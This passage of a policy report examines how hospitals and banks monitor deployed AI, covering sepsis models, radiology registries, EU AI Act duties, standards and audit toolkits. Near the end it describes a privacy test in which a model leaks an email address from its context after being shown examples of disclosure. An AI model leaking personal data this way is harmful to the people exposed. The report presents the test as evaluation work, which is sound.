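Consumer products cause similar confusion. ECRI told Congress that users often can't tell a clinically tested device from a wellness product that looks the same. Makers of wellness products don't have to report problems, so even the FDA's imperfect injury reporting system doesn't cover these products.

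Models that hospitals build for their own patients are also awkward to regulate. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models built and used at academic medical centres, rather than treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. The case for lighter rules is that the people who built such a model can see its effects and change it. But they may also be its strongest supporters, so someone else in the hospital should check the results.

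### How many hospitals check their models

Hospitals are left to monitor tools that the device rules don't cover, and much of what happens to the tools they do cover. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test.

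The figures seem to have improved. In a federal analysis of the 2024 survey, about 80% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated it for accuracy, and about three-quarters said they evaluated it for bias. The two analyses may not have counted the same things, however, and a hospital that tested its AI only once, before launch, could truthfully say yes. The hospitals were also reporting on themselves, so the real figures are more likely to be lower than higher.

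The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Two of the guidance's seven elements concern AI tools already in use. Under these, hospitals should monitor the quality of the tools continuously, watching riskier ones more closely, and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. The other five elements cover governance, privacy, data security, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

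The guidance is voluntary and sets no thresholds. It could still influence hospitals, because they depend on accreditation and pay attention to what the Joint Commission might require next. A hospital manager who wants a budget for monitoring can now cite it to the board. If the guidance stays voluntary, the hospitals least able to monitor will probably be the ones that ignore it.

Radiology has gone further than most specialties in monitoring AI. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects the output of AI tools from many hospitals and compares it with what the radiologists wrote in their reports. A hospital can see whether agreement between the two is falling and how its results compare with those of other sites. A drop at every site after an update is probably caused by the software, while a drop at only one hospital may have a local cause, such as a new scanner.

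The radiologist's report is a convenient outcome label because it arrives the same day at no extra cost, but the radiologist may have seen the AI's answer first. If the software misses ten bleeds and the radiologists, reassured, overlook four of them, the registry will count six misses and four correct results. Hospitals could check for this by asking a second radiologist, who hasn't seen the AI's output, to read a small random sample of scans.

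### What a working hospital programme tracks

Duke's health system has specific checks for its chart-search assistant and a general process for clinical algorithms. Teams have to register an algorithm with an oversight committee, which reviews it between stages. After development, the algorithm runs silently on live data. A limited group of staff then use it while the team measures whether it helps. It goes into general use only after these stages, and monitoring continues. Under this process, Epic's first sepsis model might not have passed the silent stage at Michigan.

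The four health systems that tested version 2 show in more detail what a hospital can measure once a model is live. They trained it on data from their own past patients. When they switched it on, they kept version 1 running with its alerts turned off, which let them compare both models on the same patients.

| What they measured | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Whether alerts are worth a nurse's time |
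| Hours between the first alert and sepsis | Whether staff have time to act |
| Hours between the first alert and the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis | Whether the model tells doctors anything new |
| Alerts by time since admission | When staff will be overloaded |
| Results by age, sex, race and ethnicity | Whether some patients get worse predictions |
| Sepsis rate before and after the switch | Whether the model has changed how doctors diagnose |

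The third row is especially useful for a model like version 1, which used antibiotics as a warning sign and so relied partly on doctors' own suspicions. In the cases version 2 caught, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

These were one-off measurements over periods from two months to about a year and a half. A hospital that repeated them would have to choose an interval that suits its size. Emory's six hospitals had about 940 sepsis cases a month, enough to measure a 60% catch rate to within about three percentage points. MetroHealth had fewer than 150, so its monthly figure could be off by eight points. It would do better to measure the catch rate every quarter and count alerts every day.

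*Clinical Domain* reports that a sepsis system at the Cleveland Clinic found 46% more cases than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts, across more than 760,000 patient visits. It attributes these results to careful local testing before launch and sustained monitoring afterwards. The figures come from the clinic itself, and the comparison could make the new system look better than it is if the older tools were poor.

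A list of metrics doesn't specify who can switch the model off. Schabacker told buyers to decide this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides the question into three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Different people can make these decisions.

Schabacker also doubted that a brief human look at each result offers much protection. A hospital that requires doctors to review every X-ray read by AI has to specify what they should check and audit whether those checks work.

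### Twelve deployments with no oversight described

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

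The finding doesn't support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Papers about new models usually focus on whether the model works, and researchers may leave out a monthly committee meeting because it seems too dull to publish. They may also have written the paper before any long-term routine existed. Yesil doesn't name the reviewers or explain how they chose the studies, so it's hard to judge how typical the 12 were.

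Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if they were a random sample and those that mentioned no oversight had none, up to 22% of all deployments could have a formal oversight mechanism. At that rate, a sample of 12 would still have a one-in-twenty chance of containing none. Duke and Stanford have both published accounts of how they monitor their language-model tools, so monitoring programmes do exist.

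The omission also means that a hospital that wants to set up oversight can't find an example to copy in these 12 studies. It suggests that journals and peer reviewers don't insist on the information, though they could easily start. To find out what hospitals actually do, researchers would have to ask them who can switch each tool off and when somebody last looked at its results.

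## Laws, standards and toolkits that apply across sectors

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals and banks to assign competent, trained people with enough authority to oversee each high-risk AI system they use. The Act is binding, unlike SR 26-2 or Singapore's financial guidelines, and a deployer that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But most of the duties don't apply yet, and they contain few numbers because they cover everything from credit scores to brain scans.

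The Act calls the developer the "provider". A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, and has both sets of duties.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, covers the European Commission's draft guidelines and lists four high-risk uses in essential services. The table also includes medical devices and some systems that are not high-risk.

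| System | High-risk? | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding who is eligible for public benefits, including healthcare | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting emergency calls | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical-device software that needs an outside assessment before sale | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
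| Detecting financial fraud | No | |
| Trading, or scoring companies for loans | Not listed | |

Under the Act's recitals, models that calculate how much capital a bank or insurer must hold also aren't high-risk. An agent isn't high-risk merely because it can send payments, so a bank would have to rely on other rules to decide how to monitor it.

The Act's scope is still uncertain for insurers. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, explains on behalf of European actuaries that the final guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall under the Act. Much depends on whether a conventional statistical model counts as AI. Developers can also argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. If they do, they must document that judgement and register the system.

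### When the duties start

The duties for credit scoring and the other listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It cites two reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

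It is less clear when developers must start to monitor their systems and report serious incidents. The text that sets the new dates doesn't mention the chapter of the Act that contains these two duties. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says incident reporting starts on the later dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says both duties have applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The later dates make more practical sense, because the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check don't apply until then.

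Many existing systems will stay exempt for longer, because the Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that first sells a sepsis score in July 2028 could keep selling the same version to new hospitals for years without taking on the Act's high-risk duties, though medical-device law would still apply. This exempts models that nobody updates, which are the most likely to become less accurate as patient populations change. It also gives developers a reason to delay improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

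### What the Act fixes and what it leaves open

| Duty | What the Act fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Systems must record events that help people find risks and monitor performance; deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Which details to record, except for some biometric systems |
| Human oversight | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop the system | How many errors they should catch, and how much time they need |
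| Deployer's monitoring | Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, and suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous | Metrics, thresholds and frequency |
| Developer's monitoring plan | Developers must actively collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system exists | Metrics, thresholds and frequency |
| Serious-incident reports | Deadlines of 15, 10 or 2 days | How to recognise an incident that consists of many small errors |

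**Logs.** Article 12 of the EU AI Act describes what logs should make possible and leaves the developer to decide what to record. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Six months is enough to check a sepsis alert, but a lender needs its logs for longer to compare a default prediction with the outcome a year later. Banks keep their logs under financial law.

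**Oversight.** Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between developers and deployers. Awareness may not help much, since even the physicians with AI training in the Pakistani trial did worse when some of the advice was wrong. A hospital could comply with Article 14 without finding out how many wrong scores its staff accept.

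Deployers may also struggle to prove that oversight exists. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often offer an organisational chart as evidence. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, prefers evidence that names a reviewer, states what triggers intervention and records what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These three items resemble the owner, threshold and action in a good monitoring specification.

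Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a hospital that does only what the article requires can monitor only as well as the developer's instructions allow. The developer must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This gives the hospital a metric and a baseline, but doesn't oblige it to investigate a five-point drop.

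Under the same article, a bank meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules already in financial law. If those rules don't mention fairness between groups of applicants, the AI Act doesn't add a fairness metric.

**The developer's plan.** Article 72 requires developers to collect data "actively and systematically", so a company that only waits for complaints wouldn't comply. This is stricter than one possible reading of the quality rules for American device makers. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, but the Omnibus replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give companies more flexibility.

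A voluntary template suits a duty that covers AI for both lending and medical scans. But developers of credit models will have only three months between the deadline for the template and the start of their main duties. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already offers some help in its *Post-market monitoring guideline*, which has annexes of indicators, including some for security and user behaviour.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These are the most exact numbers in the Act's monitoring duties, but the deadlines start only when the developer or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a model gradually starts to miss more cases and nobody counts them, the reporting period does not start.

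For medical devices, the duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination, while injuries fall under the existing device rules. A hospital would probably find such a breach only by comparing groups of patients. The Commission was due to issue guidance on incidents in August 2025 and published a draft on 26 September.

### Permission to look for bias

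The Omnibus also eases the conflict between privacy and fairness. EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but the new Article 4a allows developers and deployers to use it to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be adequate.

This is only a permission for deployers, since the article "does not create any obligation" for them to look for bias. A bank can therefore choose not to calculate its approval ratio, unless another law requires it to.

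The conditions also suit a one-off investigation better than a monthly chart. The bank must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It could keep each month's approval rates and delete the individual records, but then it couldn't recalculate old figures if it changed the metric. It also can't pass the data to anyone else, so a small bank joining a shared monitoring service would have to send totals.

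### Standards that could supply the numbers

The Act relies on *harmonised standards* to turn its general requirements into technical ones. A developer that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. These standards are the most obvious place for metrics and test methods.

The harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have finished one, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies as EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management, or how a developer organises its work, and the Commission announced its official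 publication on 19 October. The others were still in development.

Who writes the standards also matters, because choosing a fairness metric is a value judgement even when engineers make it. Applicants rejected by a model have little chance of influencing a technical committee they have never heard of. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

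Developers normally assess their own credit models, because among the uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can require assessment by an independent body.

### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations outside the EU often use two voluntary documents. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI.

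| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| On monitoring | A system's functionality and behaviour are "monitored when in production" | The organisation determines "what needs to be monitored and measured" |
| On frequency | The organisation decides how often to review its risk management | The organisation decides when to measure and when to analyse the results |
| On thresholds | Sets no level of acceptable risk | Sets no level of performance |
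| Certificate | None | Available from outside auditors |

NIST says more about the procedures that should accompany measurement. Its monitoring plans include ways for people to appeal, for staff to override the system, and for the organisation to respond to incidents and retire the system. ISO/IEC 42001 puts more weight on proof, since an auditor must be able to see records of each decision and review. But both leave the organisation to decide what to measure. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops complained about this, two years after NIST published its framework.

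A certificate therefore shows less than many buyers might assume. Suppose a certified bank decides to calculate its approval ratio once a year and investigate anything below 0.5. The ratio is 0.75, so the bank's rule doesn't require an investigation, even though the model refuses half of the good borrowers in group B. The auditor can confirm that the bank did the calculation on time, recorded it and showed it to the right manager. A good auditor might question the 0.5, but the standard gives no alternative figure.

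Another limitation is that an auditor typically visits once a year, looks at a sample of records and may cover only part of the business. A supplier can change a model the day after the visit, and the change may go unreviewed until the next one.

The certificate is still evidence that somebody owns each system and that records exist, so the bank has a better chance of tracing a fault once it notices one. A buyer who wants to know whether a particular model works should also ask for its recent readings. The same applies to EN 18286, because a model can perform poorly even under good quality management.

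### Three designs for connecting principles to checks

Researchers and governments have proposed more specific tools. The three in the table differ most in when they run.

| | CSIRO's validator | capAI | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A running system's outputs; ethical requirements that software can check | Documents and answers from the team responsible | A model, test data with known outcomes, and evidence about procedures |
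| Procedure | Software compares outputs with the requirements | Reviewers work through the stages of a system's life | Software runs tests; staff complete a checklist |
| Outputs | Alerts and requests to rebuild the model | A review record, a datasheet and an optional public scorecard | A test report |
| Continuous? | Yes, at a frequency the user sets | No, though it covers plans for monitoring | No, though users can repeat it |
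| Evidence of use | Similar commercial products | A case study of a related kind of audit | Company trials |

#### CSIRO's validator

*Continuous RAI Validator*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a pattern (a reusable plan for software architects) rather than a finished product. The responsible AI (RAI) validator is a component inside an AI system that checks what the system does while it runs. In CSIRO's example, the route recommended by a navigation system has to meet the requirements.

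An engineer might write a requirement that the monthly approval ratio of the bank's loan model stay above 0.9. The validator would read the decision log, calculate the ratio and send an alert if it fell too low. The alert would name the model version and could trigger a rebuild.

This is the only one of the three designs that amounts to continuous monitoring, but someone still has to write a requirement that software can check. CSIRO lists all eight of Australia's AI ethics principles as relevant to the pattern, but acknowledges that outputs are hard to check against risks that are difficult to quantify.

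An automatic rebuild is risky when corrupted data may have caused the alarm, so a bank would do better to send the alert to a person first.

The known uses CSIRO lists include commercial products such as Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, which tracks bias drift, and Qualdo, which tracks data quality and model drift. These products show that companies can build and sell monitoring software, but not that customers set sensible requirements or act on the alerts.

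#### capAI and ethics-based auditing

In an *ethics-based audit*, reviewers compare what an organisation does with the principles it has adopted. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues designed capAI (2022) to help companies carry out such audits in line with the AI Act, then a proposal. It suits credit models in one respect, in that their developers will assess themselves.

At each of five stages (design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement), a company records what it did and who was responsible. The internal review record stays within the company. A shorter datasheet contains the information for the EU's public database, and the company can use a scorecard to inform customers about the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

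At the operation stage, the company has to explain how it will monitor the system and deal with problems. This would reveal that a bank has no monitoring plan, but not that its approval ratio had recently fallen. The company also needs to update the procedure for the final Act and the Omnibus.

The best evidence concerns ethics-based auditing in general. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months. The main difficulties were familiar management problems, such as agreeing on standards across a decentralised company, deciding what the audit should cover and measuring actual outcomes. The case shows that a large healthcare company can carry out such an audit, but not that its AI systems did less harm afterwards.

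#### AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and released it as open-source software a year later. It covers 11 principles, but the original software tests only fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight, a company using it answers questions about its procedures and cites documents as evidence.

To test a loan model, a bank would supply the software with the model and past applications with known outcomes. The software can compare error rates between groups, and a series of questions helps the bank choose a fairness metric. It can also estimate which inputs influence the model most and check how well the model performs on altered data. The bank runs the software on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand over the model or its customers' records.

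An AI Verify report contains test results but no pass mark. AI Verify's makers say it sets no ethical standards and can't guarantee that a system is free of risk or bias. A bank could repeat the test every month, but late or missing outcome data would still limit what the bank learned.

Of the three, AI Verify has the best record of use. Ten companies, including the banks DBS and Standard Chartered, had tried it by its launch. In 2025 the foundation that now runs it paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing companies. These trials show that firms are willing to test their systems, at least when a government invites them. They didn't track whether fewer customers were treated unfairly.

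### Two recent attempts

*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) makes monitoring one of its main pillars, together with safety, accountability, reliability and transparency. An organisation would set performance indicators and alert thresholds when it first defines the system's purpose, and would switch on automatic alerts before launch. Setting thresholds this early stops a team from choosing them to suit its results, but the organisation still decides what they are.

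The paper also shows how easily people can misread a number given without a criterion. It describes Epic's first sepsis model as generating alerts for "only 18% of admissions", as if that were too few, but most of those alerts at Michigan were false.

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) go further towards actual thresholds. Their company, Eticas, audits AI systems. The taxonomy lists 70 specific risks, and the paper follows one of them, the leaking of personal information, from definition to grade.

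The test puts an email address into a model's context and counts how often the model reveals it. GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023, never revealed the address when asked without examples. After one example of a model disclosing such information, it revealed the address 51% of the time, and after three examples, 84%. On the Eticas scale, these results have severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The worst result determines the grade, so the model gets an E. Averaging the three rates would give 45%, which would hide both the safe behaviour and the nearly complete failure.

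The paper also justifies using different thresholds for different failures. Leaks of information the user typed in reach the top severity at 60%, while leaks of personal data the model memorised in training reach it at 30%, because the people concerned may not know the model has their data.

But the disclosure rates come from a published benchmark, not from an audit of a working system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the thresholds a first calibration. Eticas keeps most of its other thresholds private, so a hospital couldn't use the taxonomy to set its own alarms without hiring an auditor or choosing thresholds itself.

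### Do toolkits close the gap?

No published study seems to have compared errors or harms at organisations that adopted CSIRO's validator, capAI or AI Verify with those at similar organisations that didn't. The same is true of SMART+ and the Eticas taxonomy, which are newer. The claim that such tools close the gap between principles and practice therefore rests mostly on their design.

Research gives reasons to doubt how well toolkits work in practice. Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined 27 of them in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023). Most treated ethics as technical work and gave little help with organisational politics, such as how to persuade a manager to delay a launch. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues found that practitioners wanted help adapting the tools to their own setting and working with non-technical colleagues.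 Toolkits can also spread mistakes, as they did with the four-fifths rule.

A New York City law on hiring software is a partial test of having lawmakers rather than employers choose the metric. Employers that use such software must get an independent audit every year and publish the ratio of selection rates between groups, but the law sets no threshold for that ratio. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but outsiders can't tell because employers largely decide that themselves. Developers who use the AI Act's exception for low-risk systems will make a similar judgement, but they have to register it.

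Toolkit makers can reasonably reply that few of them promise a tool will make a system ethical. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that theirs isn't the only correct way to organise risks, and that it is valuable because other people can repeat the procedure. With a shared tool, small banks don't each have to write their own fairness software, and a regulator can compare two banks' results. Serious harms are also rare and have many causes, so it would be hard to prove that any tool prevented them, and few management practices have good evidence by that standard.

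This justifies using the tools, but not telling a hospital board that the tools have solved the problem. Researchers could also get better evidence without waiting for harm. They could give a toolkit to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals and have every hospital in the group monitor a copy of a model running on stored data. They would then plant faults, such as a change in laboratory units or a drop in accuracy for one group of patients, and record how long each hospital took to notice and what it did next.
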